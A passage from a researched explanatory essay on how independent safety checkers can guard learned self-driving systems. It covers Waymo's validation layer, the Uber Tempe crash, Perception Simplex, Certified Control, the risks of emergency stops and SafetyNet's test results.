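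A useful result would include the number of dangerous paths the learned stack proposed and the number the second stack stopped in time. If the second stack stopped all of 300 independent, representative examples, engineers could say with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of such paths. The examples would have to come from situations where the learned stack actually fails. Faults that engineers inject on a clear day may be much easier to catch than the mistakes a network makes in fog, when the second stack may also perform poorly.

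The maker would also have to report what happened after each override, including any collision from behind and any case where the fallback path was worse than the original. It should include these outcomes in the total even if the second stack correctly identified a danger.

Finally, the tests should compare the second stack with a small checker, not only with no checker. A simple system that brakes for obstacles might prevent most of the same crashes. The argument for a full stack is that a small checker has too little information about the scene, so the most important evidence is the number of dangerous paths that only the full stack catches.

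## The view that the checker must itself be learned, or that safety must be trained into the driver

A classical second stack can locate the lanes and the vehicles in them, but engineers still have to specify which paths it should accept, and some dangers are hard to specify. Waymo gives the example of a vehicle on fire ahead. The lanes beside it may be clear, so a checker that tests distances and lane boundaries would accept a path past the flames. Waymo's system includes a model that interprets images using general knowledge of the world and can prompt the car to turn around or take another route.

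Other situations depend on what someone intends. Alex Kendall, chief executive of the British end-to-end driving software company Wayve, gives an example in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*. A road worker was rolling out material at a pedestrian crossing but did not want to step into the road, and the car had to work out whether it could pass without yielding.

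Two pedestrians may stand at the same point on the kerb, one waiting for a friend and the other about to run for a bus. A checker that uses only positions and speeds must treat them alike, so it slows the car either for both or for neither.

Suppose a car passes 100,000 people standing at the kerb, and 10 of them step out. A checker that slows for everyone protects all 10 but slows unnecessarily 99,990 times. A checker that assumes people will stay on the kerb, as RSS does when the pedestrian light is red, slows for nobody until someone steps out. A learned checker that uses posture and gaze might recognise 9 of the 10 and raise a false alarm for 1% of the others. It would slow unnecessarily about 1,000 times instead of 99,990, but it would miss one person who steps out.

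Nobody knows what share of a learned driver's serious errors are errors of meaning. Missing a stopped truck is also serious, but a checker can brake for a truck without understanding anyone's intentions. Some errors of meaning also create physical dangers that a simple checker can detect. If a car misreads a police officer's signal, it may drive towards crossing traffic, and the checker can brake for that traffic, though perhaps too late. A closed road is harder to detect this way because the road may be physically clear. That may have been true for the Waymo cars that entered a freeway construction closure in 2026, and if so, a checker based on stopping distance would have had no reason to brake.

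### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo uses a checker that is at least partly learned. In August 2026, Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, described "a separate, AI-based safety system" that monitors every trajectory the driver proposes. According to Waymo, the system checks each trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if one violates a limit or risks a collision. Its techniques include reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards and penalties, and "reasoning inspired by Generative AI".

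Thirumalai's reasoning, given in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), is that even the best models hallucinate and a car cannot reload and try again. Thirumalai said that pure end-to-end systems had not met Waymo's safety bar at the scale at which it operates, but gave no figures for the comparison. Axios points out that the standards Waymo wants for the whole industry would also favour Waymo, which has a long head start in testing.

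Like simplex, this design separates the checker from the driver and lets the checker block a path. But the checker is not simple enough to verify, because nobody can write the kind of proof that exists for stopping distances for a model that judges whether a police officer is waving the car on. Waymo has not described what controls the car after the checker rejects a path.

A mixed design could keep part of the simplex guarantee. Ordinary code would test the physical limits, and a learned component could only reject additional paths. Its mistakes could then cause needless braking, but they could not let through a path that the code had rejected. Waymo may do something like this, since it told Shirouzu of Reuters that it still needs conventional rules, in the form of code and maps, to ensure safety.

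That protection disappears if the code takes its list of objects from the learned driver, and Waymo's December 2025 account of its system raises this possibility. Its *foundation model*, a large general model on which it bases its other driving models, combines camera, lidar and radar data into objects and other representations of the scene. The model's decoder then predicts what other road users will do, generates paths for the car and produces "signals for trajectory validation". The same model therefore seems to produce both the paths and some of the information used to judge them. If the validation layer has no other source of objects, it fails Koopman's test of imagining a malicious doer. Waymo calls the layer independent but has not specified which sensors and models it uses.

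The need for speed also limits how well a learned checker can interpret a scene. Waymo finds that models combining vision and language are good at interpreting unusual scenes but lack spatial awareness and are too slow for real-time control. A car travelling at 14 metres per second would cover 14 metres during a one-second check. Waymo's largest models are also too big to run in the car, so it trains smaller ones to imitate them. A checker small and fast enough to test every path may lose some of the ability to interpret scenes that was the reason for using a learned one.

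Waymo has disclosed little about how it validates the layer. Its accounts give no figures for how often the layer rejects a path, how many dangerous paths it misses, or how many of its rejections are needless. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes twelve acceptance criteria that the company applies before it releases safety-relevant software updates, expands into new areas or introduces new vehicles. Waymo (2025) reports that TÜV SÜD spent several months auditing its safety case and remote assistance programmes. The criteria and the audit cover how Waymo decides that its cars are ready and how it supports them on the road, but not which dangerous paths the layer catches.

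### What Wayve and Tesla have said

Wayve comes closest to the view that safety should be trained into the driver. In Arm's *The Future of Autonomous Driving*, Silvius Rus, Wayve's vice president of software, says each rule in a conventional system is easy to understand, but every exception needs another rule until the result is "a house of cards". Wayve replaced the rules with one large network that takes in camera images and a route map and outputs a path.

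Vijay Badrinarayanan, Wayve's vice president of AI, told Shirouzu that pre-programmed safety logic "becomes brittle" in situations that are hard to predict. Badrinarayanan said that human drivers stay safe by becoming more cautious when they do not know what will happen next. Kendall says that training can produce similar caution. Wayve's cars slow down in fog and edge forward at turns with a blocked view until they can see.

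This is a good argument against trying to write a rule for every situation, but it matters less when the rule enforces a physical limit. At a given speed, a car needs the same distance to stop for an escaped elephant as for a lorry, and a distance check works for both if the sensors detect something solid.

In the Sequoia Capital interview, Kendall says that Wayve cannot simply add data and hope that hallucinations disappear, and that the architecture must be "functionally safe" as well as learned. But Kendall also criticises the belief that an end-to-end policy needs hard constraints from a rules-based stack, saying that such hybrids often combine "the worst of both worlds" or just add cost and complexity. According to Shirouzu, Wayve's driving engine produces a safety map of the traffic and identifies safe paths, so at least part of the safety judgement takes place inside the learned driver.

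Wayve's partners nevertheless supply other software that runs with Wayve's driver. Qualcomm (2026) offers the driver together with its own Active Safety software, on a platform with redundancy and real-time monitoring. Nissan's *Next-generation ProPILOT*, a driver-assistance system due in Japan in fiscal 2027, combines Wayve's driver with Nissan's lidar-based perception. Neither company explains which software takes priority when the two conflict. It is also unclear whether the partners' software checks each path that Wayve's driver plans.

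Tesla's public arguments concern how a car should learn to drive. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, who said the company once used separate modules because they were easier to debug, but found that "codifying human values was really difficult". In a post quoted in Briefly's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, he describes choosing between driving around a puddle and briefly entering an empty oncoming lane, and calls such choices "mini-trolley problems". Tesla wants its network to learn the values behind such choices from human driving.

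*A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*, by qwagrox, reproduces another of Elluswamy's reasons, which is that the boundaries between perception, prediction and planning are ill-defined. Training one network avoids having to define them. However, the network may not produce a list of objects that a checker could use, so the checker would need its own perception. It would then require more resources but be less likely to repeat the driver's mistakes.

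Elluswamy's reasons for using a single network to drive are compatible with a separate system that brakes before a collision, but they do not show whether Tesla uses one. The puddle example is an argument against a checker that always forbids crossing the centre line. A checker that tested only for collisions would allow the manoeuvre if the oncoming lane was empty.

### Miles and architecture as evidence

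Rus would "prove" a learned driver the way society proves human drivers, by how they drive. Rus suggests looking for longer and longer videos of uninterrupted driving in complex traffic as a sign of progress. A developer can choose which videos to publish, so a complete crash record is better evidence.

A car's crash record covers the whole system, including harm that the checker causes. If needless braking leads to a rear-end crash, the record includes that crash even if every component met its specification. An architecture shows only how the car is supposed to avoid crashes. Waymo has a validation layer, but it also argues that nothing can replace driverless miles, because simulation or human supervision may hide problems that appear only when the system is fully responsible.

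Waymo has a strong safety record. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault* reports that Waymo's vehicles had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 78% fewer that injured cyclists than typical human drivers. Because these figures came from Waymo's own research, Understanding AI also read the individual reports of crashes over about six months of 2025. Some public concerns remained despite these statistics. Jones (2025) writes in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* that a few deadly incidents involving pets prompted Waymo to disclose more about its architecture.

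That record cannot show whether a car needs a learned checker, because Waymo's cars have both a learned driver and a validation layer, and the crash rate does not separate their contributions. The record is also weak evidence about Wayve, whose cars use different software and sensors. Wayve began offering rides through Uber in London in September 2026 with a licensed driver supervising, according to IoT Insider, so their crash record will also reflect the supervisors' skill.

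A good ride is even weaker evidence. In *Wayve's Embodied AI in Leonberg*, Dickmann (2025) describes a Wayve car that slowed early for an oncoming van in a narrow old-town street and made a tight left turn without forcing the van to brake hard. Dickmann, an engineer with two decades of experience in driver assistance, was impressed but left open how to build a safety case for an opaque model. The ride also included no heavy rain, snow or low-sun glare.

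As Bryan Reimer of MIT pointed out, old miles provide little information about new software, and a long record can hide a worse release. Waymo's figures through June 2026 imply about 3 crashes with serious or fatal injuries, where human drivers would have had about 58. If its next release were no safer than an average human driver, it would have about two such crashes on average over 10 million miles, with a 12% chance of none. Two more crashes would lower the overall reduction relative to human drivers only from 95% to about 92%. Minor crashes and near misses are more frequent and might reveal the problem sooner, as might simulation before release, but only if the new fault showed up in them.

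As long as its assumptions hold, a checker with fixed limits protects the car starting with the first mile of a new release, and in situations the fleet has never met. This advantage depends on leaving the checker unchanged. If the company retrains the checker along with the driver, or if both depend on a new version of the same foundation model, the checker's past performance, like the driver's, was measured on old software. The company could instead keep one checker for several releases and test each new driver against it, although shared training data might still leave both with the same blind spot.

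The fleet record and the architecture are therefore relevant to different questions, and neither has shown that a learned checker is better than a simple one or none at all. Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, told Shirouzu that end-to-end models should be faster to develop than traditional systems, but would not call either technology safer.

### Catch rates by type of error

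A learned checker needs the same tests as a second stack, but with the results broken down by type of error, because an overall rate could hide the difference that matters. In this invented example, a small checker and a learned one each face the same 1,000 dangerous paths:

| Driver's error | Dangerous paths | Stopped by small checker | Stopped by learned checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed an obstacle or left too little distance | 900 | 891 | 891 |
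| Misread a signal, a closure or someone's intentions | 100 | 5 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 896 | 931 |

The learned checker stops eight times as many errors of meaning as the small checker, although their overall rates are close, at 93% and 90%. If the learned checker were slightly worse at obstacles and stopped 855 of those 900 paths, its total would be 895, one fewer than the small checker's. A maker with these results should use both checkers, provided that together they do not cause too many needless interventions.

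It is hard to find the driver's errors without relying on the checker's own judgement. Waymo has a model called the Critic that reviews driving on the road and in simulation. Waymo says that without the Critic, the driver would risk "grading its own homework". But the Critic is built on the same foundation model as the driver, so it may overlook some of the same mistakes.

Human supervisors offer a more independent source. Wayve could run a checker silently during its London rides and count how many of the supervisors' interventions it would have made in time. Someone would still have to review each intervention, because supervisors can be overcautious. On a drive from London to Cambridge, a Wayve car hesitated over a motorway lane change as another car approached quickly from behind, and the supervisor took over. Rus says the car might have done the right thing without help.

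Incidents involving driverless cars can provide similar evidence, even though these cars have no supervisor on board. For each car that entered the freeway closure, Waymo could disclose whether the validation layer accepted the path, rejected it too late, or rejected it when the car had no better path.

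## Whether the checker can see what it must judge

Every guarantee described so far depends on the checker having an accurate list of objects and their positions. The simplex theorem, the RSS distances and the occupancy sets all start from this list, so they cannot protect anyone whom it omits or puts in the wrong place. Even when the sensors detect an obstacle, the car may not avoid it. In 2018 an experimental Uber car tracked a pedestrian for more than five seconds and still hit her without braking hard.

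### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own driving system was travelling through Tempe, Arizona, at about 44 miles an hour (71 km/h) when a woman pushed a bicycle across the road ahead, away from any crosswalk. The operator responsible for supervising the car had been streaming a television show on a phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) named this inattention as the probable cause of the crash.

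The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) also reconstructs how the system classified the woman and where it expected her to go:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
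| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the system changed its classification of the woman, it discarded her previous positions and treated her as a new object that had not yet moved. It then predicted her path from the new classification: vehicles and bicycles would travel along their lane, and anything classified as "other" would stay still. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not included crossing the road away from a crosswalk among the goals it could assign to pedestrians.

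By 1.2 seconds before impact, avoiding the woman required harder braking than the system's limit of 7 metres per second squared. Uber was concerned about false alarms, so it had programmed the system to wait one second in such emergencies before acting. After that second, the permitted braking could not prevent the collision, so the system only sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown. The car hit her at 39 miles an hour (63 km/h). Uber had reduced needless interventions but increased missed ones, and relied on the operator to act when the system did not.

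The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise between commands from two sources. Uber solved both problems after the crash, with Volvo's help.

Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with the car's emergency braking switched on. The car avoided her in 17 of them, partly because slowing down gave her time to get across. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 miles an hour. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but a track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle safety organisation, supports the general result. A standard XC90 approaching a dummy with a bicycle at the same speed either avoided it or slowed significantly.

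An even simpler checker, one that ignored classifications and braked for anything solid in the lane, might have prevented the crash. The recorded speeds put the car about 28 metres from the point of impact when the woman began to enter its lane. On that road it could brake at about 9 metres per second squared, which would have stopped it in 21 metres. That left enough room to avoid her if the brakes reached full force within about a third of a second. Even if braking had begun only 1.2 seconds before impact, and at Uber's own braking limit, it would have cut the collision speed to about 28 kilometres an hour.

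Such a checker has to work from the sensor data itself. If it had used Uber's predicted paths, it too would have predicted that the woman would stay out of the lane.

### Finding an obstacle without recognising it

Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) argue in *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* that a car can avoid an obstacle without knowing what it is. A path is free of collisions if it stays out of all occupied space, regardless of which object occupies which part. The checker needs only the obstacle's distance, to within a known error, and the line on the road that the car must not cross. It can also ignore anything completely hidden behind a detected obstacle, such as traffic behind a wall, because avoiding the wall also avoids the traffic.

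This smaller task suits an older kind of algorithm that engineers can analyse. The team chose Depth Clustering, which uses a rotating lidar with a vertical stack of lasers. In each direction, the algorithm starts from the lowest beam and calculates the slope of the line from each reflection to the next. The slope is close to zero on a flat road and 90 degrees on the back of a truck. If the slope changes by more than 10 degrees between steps, the algorithm marks an obstacle.

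If two beams hit a vertical surface, the slope between their reflections is 90 degrees. The slope has then risen from 0 to 90 degrees in at most two steps, so at least one step must be 45 degrees or more, far above the threshold. If only one beam hits the surface, the algorithm finds it only if the slope up to that reflection is steep enough.

Beams spread apart with distance, so a distant obstacle has to be taller to be sure of catching enough of them. The team calculated the minimum height at each distance and drew a straight line above the results. The detector is certain to find any obstacle whose height *y* at distance *x* satisfies

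*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*,

where *k* and *b* depend on the lidar, its position on the car and the algorithm's settings.

Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, turn this bound into a speed limit. If the detector is certain to find an obstacle at distance *D*, and the car brakes at a rate *a* after a delay *L*, the highest speed from which it can stop in time is

*v* = √((*aL*)² + 2*aD*) − *aL*.

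Suppose that *k* is 0.01 and *b* is 0.1 metres. These are illustrative values. A box 0.6 metres high is then certain to be found from 50 metres away, since 0.01 × 50 + 0.1 = 0.6. The table uses the braking from the earlier scene with the stopped truck, 6 metres per second squared after half a second, and a lidar with a range of 75 metres:

| Lowest obstacle the car must stop for | Certain detection from | Highest safe speed |
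|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m (a tyre lying flat) | 15 m | 39 km/h |
| 0.6 m (a large box) | 50 m | 78 km/h |
| 1 m (a small trailer) | 75 m, the lidar's limit | 98 km/h |

In the truck scene, the car was travelling at 108 kilometres an hour and needed 90 metres to stop, so this checker could not have guaranteed the car's safety. Someone also has to decide which obstacles matter because, according to the table, a car that must stop for every loose tyre has to drive at less than half the speed of one that only has to stop for trailers.

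Weather lowers the limit further. By the team's rule of thumb, haze cuts a lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. The car in the table would have to slow to 25 kilometres an hour in haze and to walking pace in dense fog.

### What Perception Simplex caught in tests

Bansal and colleagues tested the detector on 16 randomly chosen clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo's cars. The scenes contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison suggested that the detector had missed 163 of them, but the team examined each by hand and concluded that it had missed none. In 153 cases the label was larger than the real object or out of position, and in the other 10 the detector had split one vehicle into two.

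This is a good result, but the number overstates the evidence because many of the labels show the same object in successive frames. The test also left out false alarms. The proof covers only how the algorithm separates obstacles from the ground, not the steps that remove false detections. Its bound does not limit false alarms, so a detector that reported an obstacle everywhere would satisfy it.

In simulation, Bansal and colleagues deleted a stopped vehicle from the learned driver's list of objects and varied the car's speed and distance from it. They calculated a safe limit of 17.7 metres per second (64 km/h) for a vehicle whose back was 0.75 metres high. Below that speed, the outcomes matched those of a car that braked from the first instant. The limit assumed a delay of only a hundredth of a second. With a delay of half a second, it would fall to about 52 km/h.

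Perception Simplex might not have saved the pedestrian killed in Tempe. Its decision rule compares two lists of objects. If the lidar detector finds an obstacle that is missing from the learned driver's list, and the car could collide with it before stopping, the checker brakes. If the obstacle is on both lists, the checker does nothing, whatever the driver plans to do about it. Uber's system had the woman on its list until the crash, but with the wrong classifications and predicted paths, so the rule, taken literally, would not have triggered braking.

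The design is better suited to three other fatal crashes that Bansal and colleagues list, all with public investigation reports. In these crashes, the cars failed to detect a truck, a white semi-trailer and a crash attenuator (a roadside device that cushions impacts).

### Which learned outputs a checker may use

A checker that detects obstacles but not lanes will brake for a vehicle parked safely beside the road. It could avoid this by using the learned driver's lane detection, but designers normally forbid a checker to rely on learned components. Synergistic Simplex, which Bansal and colleagues published in May 2026, allows the checker to do so under certain conditions.

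They draw the driving software as a diagram in which arrows show how an error in one part can spread to another. The checker guards the learned obstacle detector, so what matters is how any other part connects to that detector:

- An *upstream* part feeds the obstacle detector. An example is a learned stage that processes the sensor data first. The checker may not use it, because one error there could hide an obstacle from both the detector and the checker.
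- A *downstream* part, such as the planner, uses the detector's output. Bansal and colleagues exclude these parts too, because feeding their output back to the checker would create a loop that the analysis cannot handle.
- An *independent* part has no path of arrows to or from the obstacle detector. The checker may use it. They put lane detection in this group.

By the theorem, an error in the learned obstacle detector cannot cause a crash if lane detection is correct. If both are wrong, Synergistic Simplex is riskier than Perception Simplex. Suppose that a wrong lane estimate causes a crash by itself half the time, a missed obstacle would cause one 80% of the time without a checker, and a wrong lane estimate misleads the Synergistic Simplex checker half the time. When both errors occur, the chance of a crash is 90% with no checker, 50% with Perception Simplex and 70% with Synergistic Simplex.

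Bansal and colleagues reply that a car with faulty lane detection is unsafe anyway, like a car with faulty brakes. That is partly true, but an error that places a stopped truck in the next lane would not affect a checker that ignores lanes.

The definition of independence also has a gap, because two parts with no arrow between them can still depend on the same earlier stage. In the team's experiment, one end-to-end network, TransFuser++, detected both lanes and obstacles, and the two tasks probably shared many of its layers. An error in those layers could corrupt both outputs and reach the checker through the lane estimate, which the ban on upstream parts was meant to prevent. The theorem remains correct because it assumes that the lane estimate is right, but that assumption is most likely to fail when the obstacle detector is also failing.

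For the experiment, the team recorded the network driving on an empty road and replayed the same commands with an obstacle present, as if the network had missed it. They ran each case ten times:

| System | Obstacle in the lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle beside the lane: runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex, with lane information | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

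The lane information cut needless stops from nine to three. When an obstacle was in a neighbouring lane, the checker released the accelerator instead of braking, so a completed run took about 15 seconds rather than 10.5.

When a proposal violates limits, Synergistic Simplex sends those limits back so that the driving software can make a second proposal. TransFuser++ cannot accept them, so the team tested this feature on different driving software in another simulator, where the car got past the obstacle in 29 of 39 runs. Nobody has yet tested both directions of communication in one car.

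The tests all took place in simulation, in daylight and clear weather, with no other traffic and with sensors that always worked. The guarantee covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away, which excludes a pedestrian crossing the road. Because the errors were injected, the tests also don't show how the checker would perform in the conditions that make a real network fail.

### Making the driver supply the evidence

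In *Certified Control* (2021), Jackson, Richmond and colleagues argue that a checker that interprets its own sensor data can have at most two of three desirable properties: engineers can verify it, it seldom intervenes needlessly, and it seldom misses a danger. They therefore doubt that a checker with its own simple perception can work.

Snow is their main example. Suppose the checker brakes when at least a tenth of the lidar reflections ahead are close. It may miss a motorcycle that blocks fewer beams than that, but with a lower threshold it brakes for snowflakes. Software that tells snow from motorcycles would solve the problem but would be much harder to verify.

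They solve this by making the learned driver prove that its action is safe. To continue straight ahead, it has to give the checker a *certificate*, a selection of lidar reflections from beyond the car's stopping distance. Each reflection is physical evidence that nothing blocked its beam. The checker tests that every reflection is far enough away, that together they span the lane, and that no gap between them is too large. If the largest permitted gap is 20 centimetres in each direction, any object wider and taller than that within the stopping distance would have blocked at least one beam.

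The driver may leave out reflections from snowflakes, because the remaining reflections still cover the lane. If it leaves out those from a motorcycle, the gap is too large and the checker rejects the certificate. The lidar would sign its data cryptographically so that the driver could not invent reflections. The design could therefore pass Koopman's test, which is to imagine that the doer is malicious.

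The lidar checker had 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the software that filtered the snow and built the certificates. The team proved by hand that the code matched its specification and used an automated prover to confirm the argument about gaps for rows of up to 99 reflections.

Jackson and colleagues tested the system on a one-tenth-scale car, using confetti as snow. The checker accepted certificates when the way was clear. The researchers then altered the driving software so that it wrongly filtered out plastic cables, which stood in for fallen branches. The checker found the resulting gaps and rejected the certificates. The researchers give no error rates, and the version they tested did not yet include the signatures.

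Certified control handles missing data more safely than Perception Simplex. If a very dark object absorbs the lidar's beams, Perception Simplex may not detect it, whereas the missing reflections would leave a gap in a certificate. But an empty road can also leave gaps. If the lidar is two metres above the ground, a beam that is one metre above the road at the stopping distance reaches the ground only at twice that distance. For the 90-metre stop in the truck scene, the lidar would need a reflection from the road 180 metres away, and higher beams might hit nothing. A small car with a short stopping distance largely avoids this problem.

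Another difficulty is that an end-to-end policy may not produce anything resembling a certificate. Jackson and colleagues assume that engineers can justify the driver's design with a logical argument, and they contrast such a driver with end-to-end learning. However, their checker does not depend on what selects the reflections, so a separate program could probably select them for the network.

The team also designed a certificate for lane markings. The driver submits a camera image and the positions of the lines, and the checker tests whether the lines are parallel, the right distance apart and visible in the image. On recordings from cars using openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, the checker caught several wrong lane estimates, all of which openpilot corrected within a few seconds. It also rejected correct estimates when other cars hid the markings or the paint had faded.

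Bright lines on a barrier can look like lane markings, so the team added lidar reflections to show whether the lines lay on the ground. In a test with one line of tape on a raised platform, the checker rejected the false lane, but it relied on the driver's unverified estimate of where the ground was.

### Hazards with and without a shape

Jackson and colleagues consider the lane certificate inherently less trustworthy than the lidar one, because paint marks a lane only by social convention. A lidar reflection, by contrast, shows directly that the beam met nothing on the way.

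A simple detector can therefore cover a stopped truck, a concrete barrier or a fallen load, as long as the object is large enough, the air is clear and the car is slow enough to stop within the detection range. The checker can deal with these serious hazards even if the network was never trained on anything like the object.

Some solid objects can be too thin for lidar to detect. The main lidar in Waymo's dataset has 64 lasers covering 20 degrees vertically. If the beams were evenly spaced, they would be about 28 centimetres apart at 50 metres, so the arm of a level-crossing barrier could lie between two of them. Lidar also detects objects that pose no danger. A paper bag can block the same beams as a rock, and a checker that cannot tell them apart has to brake for both.

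The detector locates moving road users but does not measure their intentions. Even with perfect lidar, the checker would still have to slow the car either for everyone at the kerb or for nobody, as described earlier.

Instructions are even harder for a checker to judge. A traffic cone 0.7 metres high is easy to detect, but a row of cones across a closed road may have gaps wide enough for a car, and a checker that measures only free space would let the car through. A lidar detector can stop the car from hitting a police officer in the road, but it cannot read the officer's signals. A carmaker that uses only this kind of checker still has to show that the learned driver will handle such cases correctly.

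## Whether a safe action exists and what overriding costs

After a checker detects a danger, the system still needs a safe action to take. In the truck scene, the car could brake in a straight line, and nobody was behind it. On a busy road, the usual backup action is also to brake to a stop, but other drivers may hit the stopped car, and it may block an ambulance or end up on a railway line. Needless interventions also delay the trip.

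### Where stopping is unsafe

An automated car that stops to reach a minimal-risk condition is not always safe. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) point out in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* that the remaining risk may still be higher than society accepts. They would not call a stop a minimal-risk manoeuvre if the car stops without analysing its surroundings.

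The risk that remains once the car has stopped depends on where it is. According to Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, a hard shoulder usually carries the least risk. A motorway lane is much more dangerous than a city street because other vehicles approach much faster. A remote operator may have to decide whether to move the car. But the connection could drop halfway, a faulty car could swerve into a faster lane, and drivers who expect the car to stay put may be confused when it moves. Kröger and Brettin conclude that staying and moving may both be unacceptable.

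At a level crossing, the backup controller sometimes has to keep driving. Suppose a car 5 metres long approaches a single track at 10 metres per second, and a train needs a clear strip 4 metres wide. With the half-second delay and the braking of 6 metres per second squared from the truck scene, the car stops in 13.3 metres. If the backup controller takes over when the front of the car is between 4.3 and 13.3 metres from the strip, full braking leaves at least part of the car in the strip. A train travelling at 30 metres per second and braking at 1 metre per second squared needs 450 metres to stop, so its driver can seldom avoid a collision. The safe action is then to drive across, so the checker has to confirm that there is room on the far side before the car comes within 13.3 metres of the strip.

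A car that stops in a junction or a narrow street can harm people far from it. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) collects public reports of such stops. In 2023 San Francisco's transport agency reported that robotaxis had repeatedly stopped in traffic lanes and blocked buses, light rail and streetcars. That year about ten robotaxis stopped at once in the city's North Beach neighbourhood and could not clear the road. In 2026 a robotaxi in Austin obstructed an emergency medical vehicle on its way to a fatal shooting. The reports do not show how often such stops happen. They also include a case in which moving was worse than standing still, when a robotaxi dragged a pedestrian whom a human driver had hit first.

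Kröger and Brettin suggest keeping automated cars off roads where an emergency stop would leave them in an unacceptable position, even if they can handle the driving there. This extends ASTM's coverage rule from the recovery manoeuvre to the place where it ends. Many motorways without a hard shoulder might fail this test, unless the car could continue slowly to the next exit.

### Braking hard or gently, late or early

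Drivers can often see a reason why the car ahead might brake, such as a red traffic light, but braking caused by a fault or false alarm has no visible reason. Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, simulated a similar case, in which a remotely driven car loses its radio connection and brakes to a standstill. They took about 186,000 starting positions from drone recordings of cars following one another on a straight city street. In the simulation, the front car braked at 3.41 metres per second squared, and the driver behind braked equally hard after a delay.

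When that driver took 1 second to react, 8% of the starting positions led to a collision. The share rose to 27% at 1.5 seconds and 65% at 2.5 seconds. When the front car braked half as hard, the shares fell to 1%, 6% and 37%. These results show that ordinary following distances leave little room for an unexpected stop. The shares are not estimates of how often real cars would crash, partly because many of the positions show the same two cars a moment apart.

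Braking more gently reduces the risk of being hit from behind but increases the risk of hitting something ahead. At 50 kilometres an hour, a driver who reacts after 1.5 seconds needs a gap of 21 metres if both cars brake at 3.41 metres per second squared. If only the front car brakes half as hard, a gap of 4 metres is enough, but the front car then needs 56 metres to stop instead of 28.

A car that brakes gently has to start earlier to stop in time. In the truck scene, a car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared can wait until it is 90 metres from the truck. Suppose a lorry is following at the same speed, and its driver reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The lorry needs a gap of 60 metres to avoid hitting the car. If the car brakes at 3 metres per second squared, the lorry needs only about 8 metres, but the car has to start braking 165 metres from the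 truck. At that distance it is harder to tell whether the truck is in the lane or on the shoulder, and the truck may drive off before the car arrives. Braking earlier therefore causes more needless interventions, while braking later and harder makes a crash from behind more likely and leaves no margin for error in the measured distance.

### SafetyNet: fewer collisions and more passive driving

*SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021) measured the benefits and drawbacks of a rule-based checker in city driving. The checker sits behind a neural network that learned to plan paths from 300 hours of human driving. It rejects any path that the car could not physically follow, that breaks traffic rules such as stopping at a red light, or that comes too close to the predicted positions of other road users. It then generates paths that hold a speed or a distance, as well as paths that stop,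 and chooses the acceptable one closest to the network's proposal.

The team tested the system in simulations based on 80 hours of recorded driving. They counted an event as passive if the car was behind the human driver's recorded position and more than 5 metres per second slower. The percentages in this table are relative changes:

| Events per 1,000 miles | Network alone | With the layer | Change |
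|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 | −95% |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 | −40% |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 | −92% |
| Passive driving | 213.9 | 277.0 | +29.5% |

Uncomfortable braking probably fell because the layer also rejects paths with abrupt changes in acceleration.

Per 1,000 miles, the layer prevented about 87 collisions and added about 63 passive events. This trade-off is good only because the network alone collided about once every 11 miles. A better network would leave fewer collisions to prevent, while the layer's needless caution might not fall as much. Suppose a network collided once in 100,000 miles, and the layer still prevented 95% of collisions and added 63 passive events per 1,000 miles. The layer would then add more than 6,000 passive events for each collision it prevented.

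Stopping is probably more dangerous on a real road than it was in the simulation, where traffic could slow down to avoid the car, because real drivers do not always react in time.

Vitelli and colleagues then drove more than 150 miles in downtown San Francisco with safety drivers on board. The layer controlled the car for about 7.9% of the driving time. At the simulated rate of 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles, a car would average fewer than one collision over that distance, so the road test was too short to confirm that rate.

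The layer still failed to prevent some dangerous situations, mostly because it did not limit how close the car came to the lane boundary or fully allow for other drivers' unpredictability. In one simulated case, the network had brought the car close to the dividing line when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed. The fallback path left too little space between the two vehicles.

### A guard on unfamiliar routes

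*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tests how learned drivers handle rare hazards in the driving simulator CARLA. Each of its 100 pairs of routes presents the same hazard on the same road, once with familiar objects and layouts and once with unfamiliar ones.

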